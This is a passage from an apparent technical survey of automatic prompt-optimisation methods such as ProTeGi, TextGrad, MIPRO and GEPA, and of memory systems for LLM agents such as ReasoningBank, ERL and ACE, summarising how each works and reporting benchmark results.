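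Searching for better wording may no longer help strong models. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no gains from four families of prompt optimiser on strong reasoning models, and performance collapsed in three of five runs that had no safeguard. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compares the best prompt's gain with the gain expected from picking the luckiest of several equally good prompts. On CivilComments, a test of spotting toxic comments, the best prompt raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments) by 0.7 points, slightly less than the 0.8 expected from luck alone. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best gain was 2.7 times what luck would explain, so some improvements are real.

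Results also vary from model to model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried six optimisers, none of them Promptbreeder, on eight models solving chess puzzles. Some combinations of optimiser and model improved and others got worse. The weakest models stayed far behind even when they improved. GEPA, which diagnoses failed runs before rewriting the prompt, had the highest median gain and raised average accuracy for six of the eight models.

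## Rewriting prompts by diagnosing failed runs

Promptbreeder and similar methods rely mainly on scores, which can show that one prompt did better than another but not why the worse one failed, so they have to try a great many prompts. Other methods have a model read the failed runs, work out what the prompt got wrong, and rewrite it to fix the problem. Reflexion is similar, but it writes a note for the next try at one task, while these methods put the lesson in a standing instruction for many tasks. The model's diagnosis can be wrong, so these methods also need a way to decide which rewrites to keep.

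### Written criticism as a "gradient"

Training a neural network relies on the gradient, a calculation of how each weight should change to reduce the error. People who reach a model only through a company's servers can't calculate one for their prompt. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, used written criticism instead. Their method, ProTeGi, starts with a short prompt and some labelled examples, and repeats four steps:

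1. The model labels 64 examples using the current prompt, and the program collects its mistakes.
2. The model reads the prompt and four of the mistakes, and gives four reasons why the prompt might have caused them. These reasons are the "textual gradients".
3. The model rewrites the prompt once for each reason, then paraphrases each new version twice.
4. The program tests eight of the new versions made from each prompt, and keeps the best four overall for the next round.

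Testing every version on every example would be expensive, so the program gives more tests to the promising ones. Each round of testing goes to the prompt with the highest value of

> average score so far + *c* × √(log *t* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of examples that prompt has faced, *t* counts the rounds of testing, and *c* sets how much uncertainty should matter. A prompt with few tests gets a large second term, so one unlucky result doesn't end its chances.

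On four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and jailbreaks (attempts to make an AI system break its rules), ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average. It did 3.9% better than a search that only paraphrased prompts. In a repeat with 12 runs and very little testing per prompt, it was more accurate than paraphrasing by 1 or 2 points on three tasks and by 5 points on jailbreaks. Scores peaked after about three rounds.

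Some diagnoses were poor. In one case, the model's task was to identify jailbreak messages, and it missed a request for child-grooming techniques that was supposedly for a school project. The rewritten prompt changed the task to identifying messages about child grooming.

ProTeGi improves a single prompt. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the idea to systems that chain several model calls together. If one call answers a question and a second evaluates the answer, TextGrad passes the criticism backwards:

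> feedback on the answer = LLM(answer, evaluation)
>
> feedback on the prompt = LLM(prompt, answer, feedback on the answer)
>
> new prompt = LLM(prompt, feedback on the prompt)

This imitates the chain rule of calculus, which training uses to carry an error back through a network's layers. A longer system needs at most one extra call for each link between its parts. In one example, rewriting the prompt raised the score from 77.8% to 91.9%. The original instruction was to think step by step, and the new one was to list every item with its quantity, add them up and check the total.

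### Wrong criticism that still helped

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether false criticism pushes a prompt the wrong way, as it should if textual criticism works like a gradient. They gave the optimiser wrong answers as if they were correct, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations, with 30 runs for each of the main settings. Training on wrong answers caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Leaving the answers out caused a significant loss only on the logic puzzles.

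Longer training didn't behave like gradient descent either. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after 100 steps as after the first ten, and training prompts on wrong answers never got the model to learn those answers. These experiments cover one model and could have missed small effects.

Melcer and colleagues think the rewrites mostly add general advice, such as reasoning before answering, staying within the length limit, or not giving up too early. A model can write such advice without knowing which answers were right. Seeing real attempts still helped, because on the puzzles and the arithmetic these rewrites beat those produced by a plain request to improve the prompt.

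One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles included the false claim that every puzzle has a definite answer. The task is to work out which characters are lying, and occasionally the correct answer is "unknown". Melcer and colleagues traced the claim to a critic model's incorrect statement that all three characters in one puzzle were telling the truth. The claim raised the score because the model solving the puzzles was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". Testing the prompt's sections separately confirmed that the section containing it mattered. A rewrite can therefore raise the score even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong.

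### Searching over instructions and examples

Systems with several prompts are also harder to improve, because a better final score doesn't show which prompt caused the improvement. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) addresses this with a method called MIPRO, which first runs the system on training tasks and saves successful runs as worked examples. A model then proposes several instructions for each part of the system. Finally, MIPRO uses statistics to search for the best combination of instructions and examples.

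Two parts, each with ten possible instructions and ten possible sets of examples, already give (10 × 10)² = 10,000 combinations. MIPRO tests a small number of them and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of the rest and the uncertainty of each prediction. It uses these predictions to choose which combinations to test next. This technique, called Bayesian optimisation, works well with noisy scores. The language model only has to write plausible instructions, since the statistical model estimates which ones help. MIPROv2, the version in the programming framework DSPy, became a standard comparison for later methods.

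### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, goes back to diagnosis and combines it with evolutionary search. It works on systems with one or more modules, each with its own prompt. For example, a question-answering system might have separate modules to summarise documents, write the next search query, and give the answer. Each candidate in the search is a complete set of prompts for the system.

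GEPA first splits the training tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and scores the starting prompts on the validation set. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a candidate from the pool.
2. It picks one module to change, taking the modules in turn.
3. It runs the candidate on a small batch of feedback tasks. It records the module's inputs, reasoning and outputs, the score, and any text the evaluator produced.
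4. A model reads the module's prompt and these records, works out what caused the successes and failures, and writes a new prompt.
5. It runs the changed candidate on the same batch and discards it unless the average score has risen.
6. It scores a surviving candidate on every validation task and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

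The evaluator's text in step 3 matters because a score alone leaves out useful detail. A program that doesn't compile may score zero, but the compiler's message can identify the line at fault. When people have graded the outputs, GEPA can also use their written explanations.

In the system for HotpotQA, the original prompt for the second search did little more than name its inputs and output. Agrawal and colleagues show the prompt GEPA developed from it. Unlike Promptbreeder's winning "SOLUTION", the new prompt gives advice about the task. It explains that the first search has already used the original question, so the second should look for what is still missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

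### Choosing which candidate to rewrite

A simple search would always rewrite the candidate with the highest average. The trouble is that it may keep refining one approach after that approach has stopped improving. GEPA instead looks for candidates that do best on at least one validation task. Suppose three candidates have these scores:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
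| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The best score on every task is 1. A and C both reach it on task 1, A alone on task 2, and B alone on task 3. But A dominates C, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on one, so GEPA removes C. That leaves A leading on two tasks and B on one. GEPA chooses between them in proportion to these counts:

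> chance of choosing A = 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3
>
> chance of choosing B = 1 / (2 + 1) = 1/3

A greedy search would choose A every time. B and C have the same average, but B can do something that A can't, and its prompt may contain an idea worth developing. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front, the economics term for options that no other beats on every measure.

Agrawal and colleagues compared ways of choosing which prompt to rewrite on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and kept the rest of GEPA the same. Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four, as ProTeGi does. So about half of GEPA's gain on these tasks depended on how prompts were chosen for rewriting.

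One lucky result can keep a poor candidate in the pool. If B solves task 3 only one time in ten but happened to solve it when GEPA scored it, GEPA still picks B a third of the time. *The Resolution Hypothesis* found this kind of noise in GEPA's runs.

### GEPA compared with reinforcement learning

The main test compared GEPA with GRPO, which changes the model's weights, and with MIPROv2. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B.

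| Test | Baseline | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer, checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| PUPA, delegating without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
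| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each test, while GEPA's budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051. GRPO scored higher on AIME, 38 to 32, but AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

Most of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the system has to search for documents. On the other four tests, GEPA averages 53.6 and GRPO 53.0. A few written rules can help a great deal with search, and GEPA also received the evaluator's comments, while GRPO received only a number. GRPO gained just one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, so different training settings might have narrowed the gap.

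The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Its full budget there was 3,593, and a user could not have known at rollout 678 that no better prompt would follow. Over all six tests, GEPA's average budget was about a sixth of GRPO's.

GEPA spent most of its rollouts on validation. It needed between 79 and 737 rollouts to reach its best prompts, counting only those that produced feedback. But validation is also part of how the method learns, because GEPA uses the scores to choose which candidates to keep and which one to return. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using a smaller validation set to save rollouts, though this would make the choice between candidates noisier.

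GRPO may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to each large one:

> new weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This needs far fewer computing resources, but it limits how far the model can change. Agrawal and colleagues therefore also used GRPO to train all the weights, and reported a similar result.

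GEPA also works on models whose weights are private. On the same six tests, it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 59.1 for TextGrad and 58.7 for MIPROv2. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0. An optional step called Merge, which combines the best modules from different lines of descent, added about a point for GPT-4.1 Mini but took 2.5 points off the Qwen average.

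### Why the same edits help some tasks and harm others

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* examines individual edits instead of finished prompts. Its main analysis covers 2,095 edits MIPROv2 made across five models and eleven benchmarks. For each kind of edit, the researchers compared the accuracy changes that followed it with those that followed other edits. They gave more weight to edits that were unlikely given the earlier prompt's length, accuracy and other features, so that the prompts in the two groups were similar before editing. Four differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

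| What the edit added | Type of task | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| General directives such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Working through a sequence | −6.0 |
| Prompts for the model to monitor its reasoning | Working through a sequence | +6.2 |

A plausible explanation for the logic result is that a model told to be brief may skip the working it needs. The mathematics result is less secure because it comes mostly from 64 edits on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the unadjusted difference was 27.7 points. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.9 points, from 14 edits. Average accuracy in mathematics was 97% at the start, so edits could lower it far more than they could raise it.

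The results for sequences also conflict. Prompts that GPT-4o rated as containing more irrelevant material tended to have lower accuracy, but prompts with more words tended to have higher accuracy. The two measures may capture different things, or GPT-4o's ratings may be unreliable.

None of this proves that the edits caused the changes. Optimisers tend to add general directives to prompts that are already failing, and they often make several changes at once. A direct test would insert the same sentence into many randomly chosen prompts.

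Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, offer another explanation for uneven results, which is that on some tasks an optimiser can hardly tell a good prompt from a bad one. Suppose it tries *N* prompts on one question and samples *M* answers with each. If prompt *n* has a true success rate of *p*ₙ, and *p̄* is the average of these rates, the expected spread in the observed scores has two parts:

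> noise = ((*N* − 1)/*N*²) × Σ *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)/*M*
>
> signal = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ₙ − *p̄*)²

If two prompts succeed 60% and 40% of the time, the signal is 0.01 and the noise is 0.12/*M*, where *M* is the number of answers the optimiser samples with each prompt. The noise is twelve times as large as the signal when the optimiser samples one answer with each prompt, and falls to the same size when it samples twelve.

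Adding questions reduces the noise but can also reduce the signal. If prompt A succeeds 80% of the time on one question and 20% on another, and prompt B does the reverse, both average 50% and the optimiser has no basis for choosing between them. Gao and colleagues found this pattern on AIME, where different prompts worked best on different problems. On IFBench, a prompt that helped with one request tended to help with others.

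The p1 method doesn't diagnose failures. It picks the few training questions on which prompts differ most in performance, then uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on all 30 problems from AIME 2024 barely helped, but training on two of them raised accuracy from 47.0% to 54.0% on AIME 2025 and from 54.4% to 62.2% on AIME 2026. GEPA left accuracy on AIME 2025 almost unchanged, at 46.9%, although both models tested in the GEPA paper had improved on that exam.

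The two methods produced very different prompts. The prompt from p1 had the model write down all its thinking, including doubts and dead ends. Diagnosing particular failures can produce advice that is too specific, such as the rule in GEPA's prompt about line segments of fixed length between the axes, which is useful for one kind of geometry problem.

The choice of questions still matters a lot. A second pair brought accuracy on AIME 2025 to 50.1%, and a single question lowered it to 45.0%. Finding good questions also takes a lot of computation. The AIME analysis sampled 128 answers to each of the 30 problems for each of 16 prompts, or 61,440 answers. On IFBench, where the signal was already clear, using fewer questions made the result worse. Training on all 64 reached 39.5% and GEPA reached 39.1%, while p1 with 16 questions reached 37.4%.

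### Learning from successes as well as failures

A model that sees only failures may write a rule that breaks cases the old prompt handled well. In *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, Koh, Zhan and colleagues (2026) at LinkedIn present a program that uses a decision tree to find a group of similar examples with many errors. A model then reads successes as well as failures from that group and proposes an edit to the prompt. The program keeps the edit only if accuracy on 500 validation questions rises.

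On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini, one edit raised accuracy on 500 held-out questions from 51.4% to 60.4%.

| Evidence shown to the model | Held-out accuracy | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures and successes from one group | 60.4% | 54 | 9 |
| Failures from one group | 54.6% | 35 | 19 |
| Failures and successes at random | 59.0% | 52 | 14 |

Including successes made a bigger difference than grouping the examples. Grouped and random examples differed by only 1.4 points, which Koh and colleagues say is well within the margin of error. The validation check also led the program to reject a second edit, which fixed 7 validation answers but broke 36. On the same questions, MIPROv2 reached 59.4% and GEPA 57.0%, though both ran with reduced settings that may have lowered their scores.

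The successful edit was an instruction to return only the exact short answer, without explanation. The model had often found the right information but written a full sentence, which exact-match scoring marked as wrong. Much of this gain therefore came from how the model presented its answers.

The same may be true of MARS, a method that diagnoses all the failures in one pass. In *Learn Like Humans*, Hou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a model compare each wrong answer with the correct one and name the type of error. MARS groups the failures by type of question and topic, then writes short warnings about common mistakes and hints about how to reason for each group. It uses a validation set to choose between the warnings and the hints for each category. With GPT-3.5 and a majority vote over five answers, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 61.8% to 72.5%.

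On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same approach raised accuracy from 18.2% to 33.6%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would get about 25%, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the starting score. The scoring program may have been unable to read some answers. When the model revised its own answers, reasoning hints raised accuracy from 36.4% to 40.9%, but hints and warnings together lowered it to 32.7%. Hou and colleagues tested on only a tenth of GPQA's 448 questions, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

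Format can matter even for a strong model. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME without removing any necessary instructions. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the request. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most responses by copying the placeholder from the format instruction instead of giving its answer.

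### Requirements that the score leaves out

A working prompt usually has requirements beyond a correct answer, such as a certain format, citations, or an admission when the answer isn't available. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested what happens to these requirements when an optimiser is given only the accuracy score. They registered their hypotheses and measurements before the main runs, then used GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad to rewrite prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5.

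On HotpotQA, the starting prompt told the model to reply only with a JSON object, a standard format that other programs can read. The object had to cite the supporting paragraphs by title, keep the answer to 20 words, and say "UNANSWERABLE" if the text didn't contain the answer. A program checked each requirement, and Han and Kim calculated:

> net regression = (newly broken − newly repaired) / all test items

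By this measure, citations got worse by 10.7 to 41.6 points while accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points. The optimisers appeared to have traded citation quality for accuracy.

The real cause was mostly a length limit. The new prompts led the model to reason before writing the JSON object, and the experiment cut off every response after 200 tokens, so many ended before the object appeared. The preset rules counted these as breaking every requirement. Of the 1,110 new citation failures, 98.4% were responses with no readable object. Han and Kim then ran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

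| Measure on HotpotQA | Token limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Correct answers | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable object | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable object | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression in citations, points | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
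| Net regression in citations, points | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

With the higher limit, citations were slightly better and MIPROv2 went from last to first among the optimisers. A setting unrelated to the search method can therefore decide which optimiser looks best.

The rewritten prompts did worse on one requirement, that the response contain only a JSON object. Even with the higher limit, 26% to 62% of responses put reasoning before the object, compared with 2.7% under the starting prompt. The rewritten prompts usually still included the instruction to write nothing else, since the key phrases of the requirements survived in 61 of 63 cases. The added reasoning would break software that expects only JSON, but not software that can pick out the object. Under the starting prompt, the model usually wrapped the object in code formatting, so those responses weren't pure JSON either.

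The second experiment was planned after the first results were known, and the study covers one model and small searches of at most 500 calls. The damage was also specific to HotpotQA. On SQuAD 2.0, a simpler reading test, the optimised prompts made the model better at declining to answer questions that had no answer.

Han and Kim tried two ways of protecting the unscored requirements. The first rejected any finished prompt that broke more of them than it repaired. On HotpotQA, it rejected every optimised prompt, which lost the whole gain in accuracy. The second gave a score of zero during optimisation to any response that broke a requirement. With GEPA, this raised the share of responses in strict JSON from 19% to 74% but cut accuracy from 53.6% to 47.4%. With the 1,024-token limit, these prompts still scored lower than the unrestricted ones (54.9% against 62.2%), probably because the model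 did less reasoning before it answered.

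## Keeping lessons from one task to the next

A prompt optimiser such as GEPA stops when its budget runs out, and the prompt it returns stays fixed. But an agent in everyday use keeps meeting new tasks, and some hold lessons that the training tasks didn't. Agents with a memory save these lessons as they work and read them again later, while the model's weights stay the same. Bad feedback can do more damage in a lasting memory than in Reflexion, because a mistaken entry can affect every later task instead of only a few retries of one task.

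### What an agent can store

The simplest choice is to save whole trajectories. They leave nothing out, but they are long, and most of what they contain doesn't help with other tasks. Some systems therefore keep only the successes and use them as worked examples. Sarukkai and Zhang describe two such systems in *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents*. In one, an agent works in simulated environments such as ALFWorld, and the simulator indicates whether it reached the goal. In the other, an agent writes low-level code for machine learning, and a compiler and tests check the result. Both agents save the solutions that pass and retrieve similar ones when they get a new task.

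An agent can also save a skill as a program. When Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, had verified a routine, it stored the JavaScript code with a plain-language description. It then combined old routines to do harder tasks. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) reports that Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier Minecraft agents and reached the game's milestones faster.

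Written rules are shorter than trajectories and can cover more situations than a program. ExpeL, an early system that learned such rules, used Reflexion to retry its training tasks, compared the failed attempts with the successful ones, and wrote down rules that explained the difference. But retrying is often impossible in real work, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. ExpeL also put all its rules into every prompt, relevant or not, which works less well as the list grows.

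Whatever the form, a memory needs four operations. The agent has to extract something reusable from an attempt, store it, retrieve it when it is relevant, and prune entries that are wrong, outdated or repeated. Du writes the cycle as a pair of functions, which in simplified form are:

> action = agent(task, lessons retrieved from memory)
>
> new memory = update(memory, task, action, result, score)

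Each function feeds the other. The lessons affect what the agent does, and what the agent does determines which lessons it can learn next.

### ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a memory for agents that get one try at each task and never see the correct answer. The memory starts empty, and the tasks arrive one at a time.

1. The program finds the past tasks most similar to the new one and puts their lessons into the agent's system prompt.
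2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the task and the trajectory and labels the attempt a success or a failure.
4. A model then writes several lessons. It draws strategies from a success and warnings from a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a fuller explanation.
5. The program adds the lessons to the memory. It doesn't merge or prune them.

Step 1 uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

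> similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the system mainly on WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on websites such as a shop and a discussion forum, and on SWE-Bench Verified, where it fixes reported problems in software projects. The table shows the share of tasks completed and includes, for comparison, Synapse, which stores whole successful trajectories.

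| Test | Model | No memory | Synapse | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.4% | 57.4% |

The agents also needed fewer steps. On WebArena's shopping tasks, successful runs took 4.7 steps on average instead of 6.8. On Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, the agents got more individual steps right but still completed hardly any whole tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate on the easiest group of tasks rose from 3.3% to 4.8%.

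Extra attempts don't seem to explain the gains. Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 39.0% of the shopping tasks with one attempt and 42.2% when it took the best of five. With ReasoningBank, it succeeded on 49.7% with one attempt. Memory became more useful when the agent made five attempts at each task and compared them before writing its lessons, with a randomly chosen attempt succeeding 53.0% of the time.

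Most of the improvement came from successful runs. With lessons from successes alone, the score on the shopping tasks was 46.5%. Adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7%, a difference of about six tasks, which could be chance. The same addition lowered the score of Agent Workflow Memory, a system that stores routines, from 44.4% to 42.2%. It was designed to learn from successes, so it may have recorded faulty routines as good ones.

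The judge in step 3 was right only 72.7% of the time on these tasks. To test how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with simulated judges of known accuracy, which they made by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Scores were similar with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and perfect labels gave the best result. Much of a lesson's content comes from the trajectory, so the lesson may still be useful when the label is wrong. Melcer and colleagues similarly found that prompts improved despite wrong answers in the training data. But a real judge doesn't make mistakes at random. If it misses the same kind of error every time, the memory will fill with consistent but wrong lessons.

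### Choosing lessons for the task at hand

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at retrieval. Its method, ERL, also learns from single attempts, but in the main experiments the agent finds out whether it actually succeeded. After each task, a model writes an analysis and a guideline consisting of a trigger and an action. For each new task, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, reads all the stored guidelines and picks the 20 most relevant.

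The tests used Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. It comes in separate "universes" with the same apps but different contacts, files and calendars. The agent, GPT-5 mini, collected lessons in eight universes and then worked in two others. It therefore helped to remember how the email tool works, but not somebody's email address.

In one run, the agent had to order a craft kit, reschedule a dinner and tell the guests, and delete some saved properties. It first tried to email the guests using their names instead of their addresses, got an error, then looked up the addresses and resent the email. The run counted as a failure, and the agent blamed the email error. This diagnosis is doubtful because the agent had already corrected that error and could have gone wrong elsewhere in the task. But the guideline it wrote, to look up addresses before sending an email, is still good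 advice.

| Method | Carrying out actions | Searching | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 43.1% | 53.6% | 48.3% |
| Past trajectories as examples | 41.7% | 51.2% | 46.4% |
| ExpeL | 45.8% | 56.0% | 50.9% |
| ERL, lessons chosen by embeddings | 50.7% | 56.0% | 53.3% |
| ERL, lessons chosen by a model | 51.4% | 60.7% | 56.1% |
| ERL, lessons from successes only | 52.1% | 47.6% | 49.9% |
| ERL, lessons from failures only | 50.0% | 67.9% | 58.9% |

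When the program chose lessons at random, performance peaked at 40 to 60 lessons, with a best average of 53.8%, and then fell. Choosing lessons with embeddings did no better. Embeddings tended to match tasks that used the same apps, but the agent may not make the same mistakes on those tasks.

Memory mostly made the agent more reliable. The share of tasks it completed in all three of its runs rose by 8.3 percentage points for actions and 10.6 for searches, while the share it completed at least once rose less. The lessons seem to have helped the agent avoid slips on tasks it could already do.

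The figures are uncertain because there were only 76 test tasks, 28 of them searches. Allard and colleagues also compared five settings for the number of lessons on the same test universes, and the headline 56.1% is the best of the five results. Hu and Tang's analysis suggests that a figure chosen this way will be somewhat too high. On customer-service tasks, the improvement was much smaller, from 36.7% to 38.0%. ERL also raised the cost of an evaluation run by 40%. More than half of the increase came from writing the lessons and choosing between them, and most of the rest came from the agent reading about 20,000 extra tokens of lessons at every turn.

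Allard and colleagues then withheld the outcomes, so the agent had to judge for itself whether it had succeeded. Its judgments were correct 70% of the time, and its average score fell from 56.1% to 51.2%. That is still above the 48.3% it scored without memory, but the agent lost well over half of the gain from memory.

### Context collapse

A memory that only grows will eventually become too long to read. One solution is to have a model rewrite the whole memory from time to time. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, a 2025 method, the model keeps one document of strategies and code snippets and rewrites it after every task to take the latest attempt into account.

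*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, the set of errands across simulated apps. After 60 steps, the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the document in 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, a failure the paper calls context collapse. With no memory, the agent scored 63.7%. An agent with a nearly empty document shouldn't do much worse than one with no document, so some of the gap between 57.1% and 63.7% may be noise, but the agent had clearly lost what it had learned.

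They link it to a milder problem called brevity bias, the tendency of prompt optimisers to settle on short, general instructions. In earlier work on generating software tests, repeated optimisation kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Such advice is reasonable, but it leaves out the quirks of a particular tool, which are often what an agent most needs to remember.

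### How ACE edits its playbook

Their own method, ACE, keeps a playbook of separate entries and changes only a few at a time. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and two counters for how often it has helped or done harm. An invented example might read "Entry 14, helpful 6, harmful 1: read every page of results before counting them". The same model plays three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context. It also marks which entries were useful and which were misleading.
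2. The reflector reads the trajectory and any feedback, works out what went right or wrong, and states the lessons. It can revise them over several rounds.
3. The curator compares the lessons with the playbook and writes only the new entries that are needed.

An ordinary program then adds the new entries and updates the counters. It uses embeddings to find and merge entries with nearly the same meaning, and it can prune old or unhelpful ones when the playbook gets too long. Because no model rewrites the full text, one careless summary can't erase the other entries. The counters record the generator's opinion of each entry, so they don't measure how runs with the entry compare to runs without it.

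Much of ACE's benefit came from making small edits to the playbook. On AppWorld's normal tasks, the agent averaged 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% when ACE rewrote the playbook in full each time, and 70.3% when it made small edits. Other parts of the method mattered less. Across the normal and harder tasks together, going through the training tasks only once lowered the average from 59.4% to 56.8%, and removing the reflector as well lowered it to 55.1%.

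While learning on AppWorld, ACE also read and wrote far less text than GEPA, using 39 million input tokens compared with 204 million. But in that comparison ACE made only one pass through the tasks, with one round of reflection, whereas the main results allowed up to five of each. After learning, the ACE agent read more than twice as much text per task because its playbook is long. Model providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and in a test with GPT-5.1 this discount cut input costs by 83%.

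Longer playbooks aren't always better. On a financial test, limiting the playbook to 10,000 tokens gave the same accuracy as allowing 100,000. When Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *RIZZ*, ran ACE on a long series of varied tasks, the playbook outgrew the model's 200,000-token context and the agent failed outright on long inputs. Zhang and colleagues expect long playbooks to help little on tasks such as HotpotQA, where a few general instructions are enough. ACE's gains were largest on tasks with many specific rules to learn. On a test of medical diagnosis, for example, ACE raised accuracy from 75.2% to 90.2%, while GEPA reached 76.4%.

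### With and without reliable feedback

Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with and without ground-truth labels, so their results show how much the lessons depended on the labels. The results in this table are all for DeepSeek-V3.1. The agent learned from training tasks before the test, except in the last column, where it learned from the test tasks themselves, answering each one before drawing a lesson from it.

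| Test | No memory | Learned beforehand, with labels | Learned beforehand, without labels | Learned during the test, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Formula, financial calculations | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| FiNER, financial tagging | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% | 67.3% |

On AppWorld, labels made little difference. The agent carries out tasks by writing code, so it sees an error message whenever it calls a tool incorrectly. These messages can't show whether it paid the right person, but they give it enough information to learn how the apps work.

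On FiNER, the agent has to tag items in company reports with one of 139 labels, such as a particular type of debt or expense. The task itself gives no feedback when the agent picks the wrong one. Without the answers, the reflector can only reread the agent's choice and judge it, which is intrinsic self-correction with the results saved for later. Learning before the test barely raised accuracy, and learning during the test lowered it by 3.4 points. Dynamic Cheatsheet's accuracy also fell, to 68.3%.

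Without labels, the model also gets no outside feedback on the calculations in Formula, yet ACE improved a great deal. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, so its own judgement is probably more reliable there than on tagging.

Not every model got worse on FiNER when it learned without labels. Under the same conditions, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 70.5% with GPT-OSS-120B, from 73.5% to 75.2% with GPT-5.1, and from 62.5% to 63.6% with Llama 3.3. But when the models learned beforehand, all four did better on FiNER with labels than without, by 0.7 to 7.2 points.

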